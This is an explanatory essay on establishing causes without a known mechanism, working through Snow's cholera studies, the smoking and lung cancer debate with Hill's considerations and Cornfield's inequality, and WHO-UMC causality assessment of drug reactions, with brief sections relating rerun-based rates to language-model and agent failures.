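# How causes are established without a known mechanism, and what carries over to AI failures

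## What it means to find a cause without knowing the mechanism

People often have to decide what caused a harm before anyone can explain how the cause works. Drug regulators face this problem when patients on a new medicine start falling ill, and so do epidemiologists in an outbreak. They have developed methods that compare cases in which the harm occurred with cases in which it did not. Engineers who investigate failures of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to use the same reasoning, since they can observe what an AI system does much more easily than explain how it came to do it.

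The standard historical example is cholera. On the night of 31 August 1854, the disease broke out around Broad Street in Soho, London, and within ten days it had killed more than 500 people nearby. John Snow, a London physician, suspected the street's water pump. He took a list of early deaths and asked the families what the dead had drunk. Of the 73 who had died in the pump's neighbourhood, at least 61 had used its water. Snow (1855) recounted in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* that he presented his findings to the parish authorities on 7 September, and the pump's handle was removed the next day.

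Snow did not claim that removing the pump handle ended the outbreak. New attacks had peaked at 143 on 1 September and had fallen to 12 on the day the handle came off. Most residents of the worst-hit streets had fled by then. He wrote that he could not tell whether the well was still dangerous when people stopped using it.

In an inquiry like this one, the suspected cause is called the *exposure* (here, drinking from the pump) and the harm is called the *outcome* (here, an attack of cholera). The *background rate* is how often the outcome occurs without the exposure. London already had some cholera that August, and Snow attributed two of the deaths on his list to it.

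A *mechanism* is the set of parts and steps inside a system by which a cause produces its effect. Snow's theory of cholera's mechanism was that some matter from a patient's evacuations got into water or food, entered the next person's gut and multiplied there. He could not show this happening, and the government's scientific committee did not believe him. *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998) describes how the committee's microscopist, Arthur Hassall, found swarms of tiny organisms in every sample of cholera stool he examined and concluded that they thrived on the disease rather than causing it.

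The rest of the mechanism took more than a century to work out. Robert Koch identified the cholera bacterium in 1884 but was wrong about how it makes people ill. According to *A De in the life of cholera* (Hall, 2011), this error held research back until Sambhu Nath De's experiments in 1959. De showed that the bacterium releases a toxin that acts inside the gut. In the 1970s physiologists found that the toxin raises the level of a signalling molecule, cyclic AMP, in the lining of the intestine, and that the lining then secretes chloride and fluid (Al-Awqati, 2024, *The forgotten pandemic*). Knowledge of a mechanism therefore comes in degrees. Snow knew that cholera spread from sewage to the mouth, and Koch knew which organism caused it, but neither knew the chemistry by which it makes people ill.

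### Three questions that are easy to run together

Can this exposure cause this outcome? Did it do so on this occasion? How does it do so?

The first question is about *general causation*, whether an exposure can produce an outcome, or raise its rate, in some population. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, assigns this question to epidemiology. The second question is about *single-case causation*, which lawyers usually call specific causation. The third is what the mechanism is, and much of toxicology research addresses it, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025).

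Answering one question does not settle the others. Snow mentions a woman who fell ill after nursing a cholera patient near Broad Street, and he supposed she had caught the disease in the neighbourhood of the pump. She may have drunk the water, but on Snow's own theory she could just as well have caught cholera from the patient. Proof that the pump could give people cholera would not show which happened.

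Sometimes a single case is much clearer. A widow in Hampstead, some miles away, liked the taste of Broad Street water and had a bottle of it brought to her by cart. She drank from it on 31 August and 1 September and died of cholera on 2 September. A visiting niece also drank it, went home to Islington and died. Snow thought this was perhaps the most conclusive evidence he had. Neither place had any other cholera at the time, so almost nothing else could account for the two deaths. A cause does not have to produce its effect every time. A servant who drank from the same bottle escaped serious illness, as did many people in Soho who used the pump.

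Some philosophers and doctors think a causal claim needs a mechanism behind it, and others don't. Separating the three questions makes their dispute much easier to follow.

### A cause as a comparison

Epidemiologists define a cause by asking what would have happened without it. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a standard textbook, explains the idea with two imaginary heart transplant patients. Zeus dies within five days of his transplant. Suppose we somehow know that he would have survived those five days without it. Then the transplant caused his death. Hera survives, and would also have survived without a transplant, so the operation had no effect on her five-day survival.

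Y(1) is a person's outcome with the exposure, and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it. Death counts as 1 and survival as 0. The exposure has a causal effect on that person if Y(1) and Y(0) differ. They differ for Zeus, who has Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, but not for Hera, for whom both are 0.

In practice, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Zeus had the transplant, so we can observe Y(1), his outcome with it, but not Y(0), the outcome he would have had without it. *Identifying culture as cause* (2024) illustrates this with a headache pill. A person either takes the pill or does not, and adding more people to the study would not reveal that person's other outcome.

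So investigators turn to groups and ask what share of a population would have the outcome if everyone were exposed, and what share if no one were. The difference is the average causal effect. Comparing two real groups can estimate it, provided the groups would have had similar outcomes under the same exposure. Random assignment is the surest way to get such groups. But averages can hide individual effects. For example, a treatment that kills one patient in ten and saves another one in ten leaves the death rate unchanged.

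Snow made a comparison of this kind in Soho. The Poland Street workhouse stood among houses struck by cholera, but it had its own well, and its inmates never sent to Broad Street for water. Five of its 535 inmates died of cholera. Snow estimated that more than a hundred would have died if the workhouse had had the same death rate as the surrounding streets.

### Relative risk and confounding

The government committee had one fair complaint about Broad Street. It found insufficient evidence that people who drank from the well had suffered at a higher rate than neighbours who drank from elsewhere. Snow had shown that most of the dead used the pump, but in a street where nearly everyone used it, that would have been true whatever had killed them. Comparing death rates also requires counting the survivors who did and did not use the pump.

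Snow's other inquiry of 1854, in south London, provided one. Two companies sold water there. The Lambeth Company had recently moved its intake upstream, out of reach of the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company still drew sewage-laden water from the Thames at Battersea. For every house where someone had died, Snow worked out which company supplied it. He checked receipts and tested the water for salt rather than rely on what residents told him. Southwark and Vauxhall's water contained about forty times as much salt as Lambeth's. The figures below, for the first four weeks of the epidemic, come from Snow's *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856).

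| Water company | People supplied | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall (contaminated) | 266,516 | 286 | 107 |
| Lambeth (clean) | 173,748 | 14 | 8 |

*Relative risk* is the rate of the outcome with the exposure divided by the rate without it. Here it is 107 divided by 8, or a little over 13. A relative risk of 1 would mean the water made no difference to the rate.

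The Lambeth row also serves as a background rate. At that rate, about 21 of Southwark and Vauxhall's customers would have died instead of 286, so about 265 deaths can be attributed to the water. The table doesn't show which deaths those were. Further assumptions are needed to turn such figures into a *probability of causation*, the chance that a particular person would have been spared without the exposure. American courts later had to deal with those assumptions in the Bendectin lawsuits.

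An exposure's relative risk can change with the background rate. In the last ten weeks of the epidemic, the death rates were 916 per 100,000 in Southwark and Vauxhall houses and 180 in Lambeth houses. The relative risk had dropped to about five, even though far more people were dying of the bad water than before, because the background rate had risen proportionally more. Mistakes about who was exposed can also lower the ratio. An official study that matched lists of customers to lists of deaths found a ratio of three and a half, while Snow's figures for the whole epidemic gave six. Snow blamed wrong addresses. Most of the deaths were in Southwark and Vauxhall houses, so most errors would have moved a death to Lambeth's count.

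A high relative risk can still mislead because of *confounding*, in which something else affects both the exposure and the outcome. The government committee believed that cholera came mainly from foul air, and remarked that in air and water "the impurity of one commonly implies the impurity of both". If the committee was right about the air, filthy districts would have had impure water and many deaths even if the water was harmless. Height above the river was another possible confounder. *Results of the Cholera in 1854* (1855) gives the registrar-general's finding that mortality was steadily higher on lower ground.

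South London was an unusually good place to test these rival explanations. Years of competition had left both companies with pipes down the same streets, and a house often had a different supply from the houses next door. Neighbours breathed the same air and lived at the same elevation, and each company served both rich and poor. Snow also found districts where mortality was the opposite of what crowding, dirt and poverty would predict. Parts of Lambeth by the river were crowded and dirty but had mostly clean water, and few people died there. Clapham and Battersea were thinly populated and fairly well-off, but the water was bad and mortality was very high.

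Snow had not assigned the water supplies at random, so his conclusion still assumed that the two companies' customers did not differ in any other way that affected their risk of cholera. That assumption was reasonable because both companies' pipes ran through the same streets.

### Language models and how they fail

The AI systems in the later cases are mostly *language models*. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to build up the answer. The probabilities depend on a huge collection of numbers inside the model, which *training* sets automatically. During training, the model predicts vast amounts of text, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Further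 training then rewards the sort of answer the developer wants. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's message, such as to be brief or to refuse certain requests. An *agent* is a language model with access to tools. It writes a command, other software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or something goes wrong. An agent may take hundreds of steps over one task, so a failure can appear long after its cause.

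*Sampling* matters most for anyone looking for causes. The software usually picks each token at random, giving more likely tokens a better chance, rather than always taking the most likely one. One different token early on can change everything after it. The model can therefore fail on one run and succeed on the next with the same input, much as two people can drink from the same bottle and only one of them fall seriously ill.

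Investigators can measure the rate of this sort of failure with *reruns*, in which they run the system again from the same starting point, with or without one change. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in 3 runs out of 100, and in 12 out of 100 after someone adds a line to its system prompt. The background rate is 3 per cent and the relative risk of the added line is 4. Detecting this takes a fair number of runs, because at a failure rate of 3 per cent, twenty reruns will all succeed more than half the time.

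AI investigators have an advantage over doctors because they can rerun a system, while doctors cannot rerun a patient such as Zeus. But reruns do not quite provide the missing comparison. An ordinary rerun makes fresh random draws, so a set of reruns shows how often failure follows from a given starting point. It does not show what would have happened on the original occasion without the added line.

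Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to get around these difficulties by looking inside the model. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues explain why this is still hard. A computation that researchers find may be only one of several that jointly produce a behaviour, and most current methods for tracing such computations account for a single token, whereas an agent's failure can unfold over thousands. Barez and colleagues regard these as open problems rather than fundamental barriers.

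In *AI Epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2025) cites Snow and argues for managing AI failures from patterns in outputs while work on the internals continues. Tempest-Walters is affiliated with Logia, a compliance firm, and the paper presents the firm's own protocol. The protocol scores each output for risk, accuracy and fit with an institution's guidelines, and uses the scores to predict when a human expert will overrule the system. That could be useful to a hospital or a bank. But the scores describe an output the model has already produced, and they can predict trouble well without identifying what in the instructions or training caused it, whereas Snow's inquiry identified something the parish could remove.

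## Smoking and lung cancer: Hill's nine considerations

John Snow could compare neighbours with different water supplies because two companies' pipes happened to run down the same streets. Nobody found as clean a comparison for smoking. People choose whether to smoke, and smokers may differ from non-smokers in ways that also affect their health. In the 1950s that possibility became the main objection to the claim that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Much of the reasoning that epidemiologists still use when they do not know a mechanism came from replies to this objection.

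### The hospital study of 1950

Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis could explain some of the rise, but the physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), doubted that it could explain all of the rise. The main suspected causes were tobacco and air pollution from car exhausts, tarred roads, factories and coal fires.

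They ran a *case-control study*, in which researchers start with people who already have a disease, find similar people who do not, and compare the two groups' past exposures. Their interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals. For each one, they questioned a control, a patient without cancer who was of the same sex and age group and usually in the same hospital. Anyone who had ever smoked a cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 male controls. Among the women, 19 of the 60 lung cancer patients and 32 of the 60 controls were non-smokers. Among the men who smoked, 26 per cent of the lung cancer patients smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of the controls.

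A case-control study gives an *odds ratio* rather than death rates, because the investigators decide how many sick and healthy people to include. Smokers outnumbered non-smokers by 647 to 2, or about 324 to 1, among the men with lung cancer, and by 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1, among the controls. Dividing 324 by 23 gives an odds ratio of about 14. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, provided the controls smoke about as much as the population the patients came from. This estimate is imprecise because only two of the patients were non-smokers, and one more would have lowered it to about nine.

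The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer, and they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this because the interviewers had questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. These people's smoking habits matched those of the other patients without the disease and differed sharply from those of the true cases. If the interviewers' expectations had inflated the answers, this group should have reported heavier smoking too. The lung cancer patients also did not seem to be exaggerating their smoking because they had a chest illness, since people with other respiratory diseases reported ordinary smoking habits.

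Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was "a factor, and an important factor" in lung cancer, but they had no evidence about which substance caused the disease. The only known carcinogen in tobacco smoke was arsenic. They wondered whether the arsenic came from insecticide used on the crop, in which case tobacco itself might be harmless.

### The British Doctors Study

In October 1951 Doll and Hill began a study that asked Britain's doctors about their smoking and then recorded who died and of what. Unlike a case-control study, it did not rely on what sick people remember. About 69 per cent of the male doctors then alive sent usable replies, according to the study's twenty-year report, *Mortality in relation to smoking*. The researchers updated the smoking histories from time to time and followed the men for fifty years, during which 1,052 of them died of lung cancer. The death rates below,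 adjusted for age and year, come from *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005).

| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 16.9 | 1 |
| Former cigarette smokers | 68.8 | 4.1 |
| 1–14 cigarettes a day | 130.6 | 7.7 |
| 15–24 a day | 233.8 | 13.8 |
| 25 or more a day | 415.2 | 24.6 |

The doctors described their smoking habits before anyone diagnosed them, so a diagnosis could not have influenced their answers. Even among the heaviest smokers, only about one man in 240 died of lung cancer in a given year. A cause can raise a risk enormously and still leave it fairly small, so the fact that most smokers never got the disease did not count against the theory, though some critics at the time thought it did.

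### Fisher's objection

Ronald Fisher, who had done more than anyone to develop the randomised experiment, was not convinced that smoking caused lung cancer. He accepted in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (Fisher, 1958) that the two went together. But A and B can go together because A causes B, because B causes A, or because something else causes both. If an experimenter assigns A at random, only the first explanation remains, because chance alone determines who gets A. For smoking, this would have meant forbidding a thousand teenagers ever to smoke and compelling another thousand to smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day. Fisher did not blame anyone for not running such an experiment, but he thought the nineteen studies said to confirm the 1950 result had mostly repeated the same kind of evidence.

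Fisher suggested that early lung cancer might cause smoking, since the disease develops for years before it causes symptoms, and a slight, unnoticed irritation in the lungs might lead a person to smoke for comfort. He thought it more likely that smoking and cancer shared a common cause, most obviously a person's genes. Inbred strains of mice differed in how often they got cancer, and he thought it reasonable to guess that cigarette smokers differed genetically from pipe smokers and nonsmokers.

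Fisher also cited a result from Doll and Hill's 1950 study. About 62 per cent of the smokers with lung cancer told the interviewers they inhaled, against 67 per cent of the smokers in the control group. Heavy smokers were more likely both to inhale and to get lung cancer, so inhalers should have been more common among the patients even if inhaling did no harm. Fisher considered the shortfall a serious problem for the idea that smoke damages the lungs it touches. He wrote that Doll and Hill had attributed it to patients misunderstanding the question. In fact, they had considered that explanation but thought it better to accept the finding until someone learned more about where smoke particles settle. They had also found that the difference disappeared when they compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients they had interviewed, allowing for age and sex.

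### How large a hidden cause would have to be

In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues replied to the objections one at a time in *Smoking and lung cancer*. Their most influential step was to ask how strong Fisher's common cause would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden factor, X, accounts for the whole difference between smokers and non-smokers. X might be a gene. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have X and p₀ the share of non-smokers who have it. Let *a* be the risk of lung cancer for people with X, and *b* the lower risk for people without it. Because smoking does nothing, *a* and *b* are the same for smokers and non-smokers. The risks in the two groups are then:

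- smokers: b + (a − b)p₁
- non-smokers: b + (a − b)p₀

The observed relative risk can never be greater than p₁/p₀. It equals p₁/p₀ when *b* is zero, meaning that nobody gets lung cancer without X. If *b* is above zero, it adds the same amount to both groups' risks, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For X to explain all of that difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If one non-smoker in ten had X, at least nine smokers in ten would need to have it. If one non-smoker in eight had X, it could not explain the whole difference even if every smoker had it.

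*Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) sets out a companion condition, that X must itself multiply the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold. Even in the case most favourable to Fisher, where every smoker has X and no non-smoker does, the relative risk between the groups is only *a*/*b*, the effect of X.

Barely meeting both conditions would not be enough. Suppose X is present in 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers, and multiplies the risk by ten. Smokers would then have only 4.8 times the risk of non-smokers. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) gives a stricter requirement. To explain away a relative risk of 3, both of X's associations must be at least 3 and one of them must be at least 5.45. For a relative risk of 9, the larger association must be at least about 17.5.

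None of this rules out X. In *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009), the epidemiologist Marcel Zwahlen concedes that Cornfield and colleagues could not refute every objection. They argued that nobody could name a large enough factor and that finding one seemed very unlikely. The inequality also deals only with confounding. A study that picked the wrong people or recorded their habits badly could produce a ninefold risk without any X.

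Joseph Berkson suspected that the follow-up studies had started with an unrepresentative set of smokers and non-smokers. Cornfield and colleagues replied that if selection had created the gap in death rates, the gap should have narrowed over time. According to Zwahlen, the association was stronger in the later part of the study than in the early part.

*Causation, mediation and explanation* points out that a gene also does not easily explain the rise in lung cancer, because a population's genes do not change much in a generation. Fisher had other explanations for the rise, including better diagnosis and the growth of cities, but he then needed one explanation for the difference between smokers and non-smokers and others for the rise.

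### Hill's list: the pattern of the association

In January 1965 Hill gave a lecture to specialists in occupational medicine, *The Environment and Disease*, on how to get from an association to a cause in general. He said that the decisive question in preventive medicine is whether changing the exposure would change how often the harm occurs. Finding out how the exposure does its damage might take much more research, and doctors need not always wait for it. He then offered nine things to consider once chance seems an unlikely explanation.

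*Strength* is mainly evidence against confounding, because a hidden cause would have to be large to produce a large relative risk. Hill contrasted lung cancer with coronary thrombosis, from which smokers died at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers. He thought diet or lack of exercise could easily explain a difference of that size. Ding and VanderWeele mention bad temper as another possible explanation. One study found it 2.6 times as common among smokers, and another found that smokers had 1.7 times the death rate from coronary disease. Bad temper is therefore common enough among smokers to explain the higher death rate, but only if it also raises coronary deaths a good deal. Smoking does cause heart disease, however, so a weak association can be causal.

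A strong association also need not be causal. *The Bradford Hill Criteria Don't Hold Up* (Rafi, 2018), an essay drawing on a standard epidemiology textbook, gives the example of Down syndrome, which is much more common among later-born children. These children tend to have older mothers, and the mother's age accounts for the association.

*Consistency* across studies makes it less likely that a result is due to chance or to an error peculiar to one study. In 1964, the US Surgeon General's advisory committee had 29 case-control studies and 7 follow-up studies linking smoking to lung cancer. A later reanalysis, *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, reports a combined odds ratio of 5.4 from 25 case-control studies and an average mortality ratio of 10.8 from the 7 follow-up studies. The individual case-control results ranged from 0.8 to 35.4, so the studies agreed much more on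 the direction of the effect than on its size.

Hill agreed in principle with Fisher's complaint that repetition does not help if every study makes the same mistake. He gave the example of comparing ulcer patients with hernia patients to see whether domestic crises bring on ulcers. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he may put off a hernia operation. Crises could therefore seem more common among ulcer patients even if they did not cause ulcers, and repeating the study exactly would repeat the error. For this reason, Hill gave more weight to similar results from different methods, such as the hospital interviews and the follow-up of doctors. Inconsistent results can also mislead, because some causes act only under certain conditions. For example, blood transfusions transmit HIV only when the donor's blood contains the virus.

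*Specificity* means that the exposure is associated with one particular harm. It counts against the idea that exposed people are less healthy in general, or that a study is biased in a way that would affect every disease. Hill gave the example of a nickel refinery in South Wales. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of its workers and pensioners died of lung cancer, when national rates predicted about one. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when fewer than one such death was expected. Deaths from other cancers were about normal, and all the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, yet Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call this proof of a grave hazard.

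Specificity was a weaker argument, because smoking is also linked to other cancers. In 1950 Doll and Hill found no link with the other cancers they studied, mainly of the stomach and bowel, and described the association as specific to the lung. But over fifty years of data on the doctors, current cigarette smokers died of cancer of the oesophagus at six times the rate of lifelong non-smokers, and of bladder cancer at nearly three times the rate. Hill had defended the argument in 1965 on the grounds that smoking raised the death rate from lung cancer by 900 to 1,000 per cent and the rates from other causes by far less.

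A narrower test works better. Doll and colleagues grouped 13 cancers for which earlier evidence of a link with smoking was thin or inconsistent. These cancers killed 638 of the doctors. The annual death rate was 62.6 per 100,000 among current cigarette smokers and 65.9 among men who had never smoked. If smokers had been generally prone to cancer, their rate should have been higher. Epidemiologists now call an outcome that the exposure should not affect a *negative control*.

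*Temporality* means that the exposure comes before the outcome, and it counts against reverse causation. Most smokers start young, and lung cancer appears 20 to 50 years later. This is a problem for Fisher's theory of unnoticed irritation, because he supposed the irritation might last about fifteen years. Temporality can mislead because a disease starts before it is diagnosed. A habit that begins a year before a cancer diagnosis may well have begun after the cancer did.

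Only temporality is necessary among the nine, because a cause cannot come after its effect. Hill did not make this exception, but later epidemiologists do. But Rafi explains that if the illness came first in one case, the exposure did not cause that case but might still have caused others.

*Gradient* means that the outcome becomes more common as exposure increases. In the British Doctors Study, the death rate from lung cancer rose at every step from non-smokers to the heaviest smokers. To explain this, Fisher's gene would have to influence how much people smoked as well as whether they smoked. That is possible, and a confounder that varies by degrees can produce a regular gradient. Some real causes seem to have no effect below a threshold. Rafi's example is DES, a synthetic hormone that caused vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy.

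### Hill's list: the fit with other knowledge

*Plausibility* is the consideration closest to a demand for a mechanism. If nobody can think how an exposure could cause a disease, coincidence or bias looks more likely. Hill thought plausibility helpful but did not require it, because it depends on what biologists know at the time. He quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous to blame typhus on the vermin aboard an emigrant ship, but body lice do carry typhus. Doll and Hill would have failed a strict test of plausibility in 1950, when the only carcinogen they could name in tobacco smoke was arsenic.

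*Coherence* means that the causal explanation does not seriously conflict with known facts about the disease. Smoking and lung cancer had both increased over the century, and both were more common in men. Researchers had also found changes in the cells lining smokers' airways, and substances in cigarette smoke that caused skin cancer in laboratory animals. Hill thought such laboratory findings could greatly strengthen a case, but that their absence could not invalidate what epidemiologists had observed in people.

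Fisher drew the opposite conclusion from the sex difference. He argued that women's smoking had increased more than men's, yet lung cancer was rising faster in men. Doll and Hill had already offered an answer in 1950, noting that most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had only recently begun. Their answer is good, but the exchange shows that coherence is a weak test, because people can often make an awkward fact fit by adding an assumption about delays or diagnosis.

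*Experiment*, in Hill's sense, means taking the exposure away and seeing whether the harm becomes less common. He thought this might give the strongest support, since a gene or a temperament stays the same when a person stops smoking. Doctors who had given up cigarettes died of lung cancer at a little over a quarter of the rate of those who still smoked. Cancer Research UK's *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004) reports that stopping at 60, 50, 40 or 30 gained smokers about 3, 6, 9 or 10 years of life respectively. Fisher could have answered that people who find it easy to stop have different genes, but he would then have had to explain why stopping earlier helped more.

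Removing an exposure can also reduce disease for a different reason than the one proposed. Rafi repeats a textbook example in which a city drains a nearby swamp and malaria declines. Someone who blamed bad air from the swamp would take this as confirmation, although the draining worked by getting rid of mosquitoes. The experiment shows that the swamp contributed to malaria, but not what in the swamp was responsible.

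*Analogy* makes a causal claim more plausible when a similar claim has turned out to be true. Because thalidomide and rubella had injured unborn children, Hill would accept weaker evidence against another drug or virus in pregnancy. The closest parallel to smoking in his lecture is chimney sweeps' exposure to soot, which gave them very high rates of scrotal cancer. Analogy is the easiest of the nine considerations to satisfy, because an imaginative researcher can find an analogy for almost anything.

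### Why adding up the nine does not work

Hill did not intend the list as a test. He said that none of his viewpoints could bring "indisputable evidence" for or against a cause, and that "none can be required as a *sine qua non*". People have often used the list as a test anyway. In *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria* (2025), the epidemiologists Savitz, Pearce and Rothman object to scoring an association on each item and summing the results. They argue that no algorithm can establish causation, however many tests an association passes.

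Counting how many of Hill's considerations an association meets treats them as separate pieces of evidence, when a single confounder may have produced several of them. In the Down syndrome example, the association with birth order could be strong, appear in many countries, rise with each later birth and have the right order in time. It would then meet four of the nine considerations, and the mother's age would explain all four.

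Savitz and colleagues also think epidemiologists now have better tools than Hill had. Hill used strength and gradient as indirect signs that confounding was unlikely. Researchers can instead estimate how much confounding or measurement error there might be and recalculate the result, an approach called *quantitative bias analysis*. Cornfield's inequality was an early version of it. Savitz and colleagues recommend *triangulation* too, which means comparing studies that use different methods and looking for informative disagreements. In their view, a causal claim becomes more credible as rival explanations fail but always remains tentative. Rothman and Greenland (2005) had made a related point in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, observing that philosophers agree that nobody can prove a causal claim.

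This is a good argument against scoring, and Hill would have accepted most of it, but the list may still be useful. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* relates Hill's viewpoints to three later approaches, which build on the comparison between what happens with an exposure and what would have happened without it. Seen that way, specificity becomes a search for negative controls, and experiment becomes a question of whether people who stopped smoking would have died at the same rate as other smokers if they had continued. Investigators can then use the list to think of rival explanations and the newer methods to help measure them.

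Likelihood ratios are a better way to combine the evidence than scoring, and Zwahlen reads the 1959 paper as an informal exercise in using them. Each ratio compares how probable a finding would be if smoking caused lung cancer with how probable it would be under a particular rival explanation. A finding that both explanations predict equally well favors neither, however impressive it looks. If the findings are independent, their ratios can be multiplied. Hill closed with much the same question: "is there any other answer equally, or more, likely than cause and effect?"

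### How much evidence an action needs

Hill thought evidence should be judged on its merits, regardless of what depended on the answer, but that how much evidence was needed to act should depend on the consequences of acting. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness "on relatively slight evidence", because restricting it by mistake would do little harm. Fair evidence might justify replacing a suspect industrial oil. But he wanted "very strong evidence" before making people give up cigarettes, or the fats and sugar they liked. He added that strong evidence did not mean answering every critic before acting.

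Fisher agreed with Hill that the standard of evidence should depend on the action. He thought a smoker who cared little for the habit could sensibly give it up as insurance against a danger that nobody had measured. But he wanted the evidence examined much more carefully before a publicity campaign frightened perhaps a hundred million smokers. He and Hill disagreed about whether the case against smoking had met the standard. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues wrote that they suspected most people would have considered the matter settled if the same findings had concerned a new substance with no large industry behind it.

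## Judging one suspected drug reaction: the WHO-UMC system

Hill's nine considerations help to decide whether an exposure can cause a disease in a population. Drug regulators also have to judge individual cases. When a doctor, pharmacist or patient reports a suspected harm from a medicine, an assessor tries to decide whether the medicine caused it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than two million such reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011 (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*).

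Ruth, an invented patient, starts a new tablet to prevent migraines. On the sixth day she comes out in hives, which a nurse sees and records. She stops taking the tablets, and the hives clear within three days. But she had a cold the week before, and viral infections can also cause hives.

### What a report contains

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization (WHO), developed a score for how complete a report is. *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided* lists the ten items in the score, including the patient's age and sex, the reason for the treatment, the dose, the outcome and the time between starting the drug and falling ill (the time to onset). A complete report scores 1. According to *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*, leaving out the time to onset halves the score,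 and leaving out the age, sex, outcome or reason for treatment multiplies it by 0.7 for each missing item. A report without the time to onset or the outcome therefore scores at most 0.35.

Most reports are far from complete. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* (Matlala, Lubbe and Steyn, 2023) examined 8,438 reports and found an average completeness score of 0.456. Only 11.3 per cent scored above 0.8, the threshold for a well-documented report.

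Even a complete report usually leaves the cause uncertain, because people who take medicines are often already ill and many take several medicines at once. Ruth's report could score 1, and an assessor still might not be able to tell whether she would have had hives without the tablets.

### The six categories

The WHO-UMC system sorts cases into six categories. The table compares the four that express a judgement about the cause, using the criteria in Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*.

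| Category | Timing | Other diseases or drugs | After stopping the drug | After taking it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Plausible response | Satisfactory result, if necessary |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | Reasonable response | Not required |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear | No criterion |
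| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Offer plausible explanations | No criterion | No criterion |

The other two categories are for cases that an assessor cannot judge. "Conditional" means that more data are needed or on their way, and "unassessable" means that the information is inadequate or contradictory and nobody can add to it.

Ruth's case is "possible". The timing is reasonable and she recovered after stopping the tablets, but the cold could also explain her hives. If she had not had a cold and the assessor found no other likely cause, her case would be "probable". The two categories differ mainly in how likely it is that something other than the drug caused the reaction.

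A rating of "certain" also requires the event to be an objective and specific medical disorder, or an effect that pharmacologists already recognise. Applied Clinical Trials' *Interexpert Agreement on Adverse Events' Evaluation* gives the example of grey baby syndrome, which occurs in newborns who lack an enzyme needed to metabolise the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Few reactions to a new drug are this distinctive, so the first reports of a new hazard will rarely qualify as "certain".

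The assessor has to decide what counts as "reasonable" or "unlikely". Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) describe the system's guidelines as "intentionally non-explicit" in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*. Regulators often reduce the six categories to two, counting certain, probable and possible cases as "related" to the drug. Ruth's case would count as "related" even though a cold might explain it just as well.

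### Stopping the drug and taking it again

*Dechallenge* means withdrawing the suspected cause to see whether the effect goes away, and *rechallenge* means reintroducing it to see whether the effect comes back. A result is positive if it points to the drug. Ruth's dechallenge was positive because her hives cleared after she stopped taking the tablets.

A positive dechallenge is fairly weak evidence, because many illnesses get better anyway. If a cold caused Ruth's hives, they might have cleared in the same three days even if she had kept taking the tablets. Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023), in *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, warn about illnesses that come and go and treatment given for the reaction. If the nurse had given Ruth an antihistamine, it could have cleared the hives whatever their cause.

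Stopping several drugs together causes a similar problem. *Correlation versus Causation?*, a study of the painkiller flupirtine and liver damage, describes 32 cases in which patients improved after stopping treatment, but the reports did not mention whether the patients were taking anything else. The patients may have stopped other painkillers at the same time, and one of those could have caused the liver damage.

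A negative dechallenge does not rule out the drug either, because some harms last longer than the exposure that caused them. Liver damage can take a long time to heal, and a birth defect remains after the mother stops taking the drug. If the patient took only one dose, there is nothing to withdraw.

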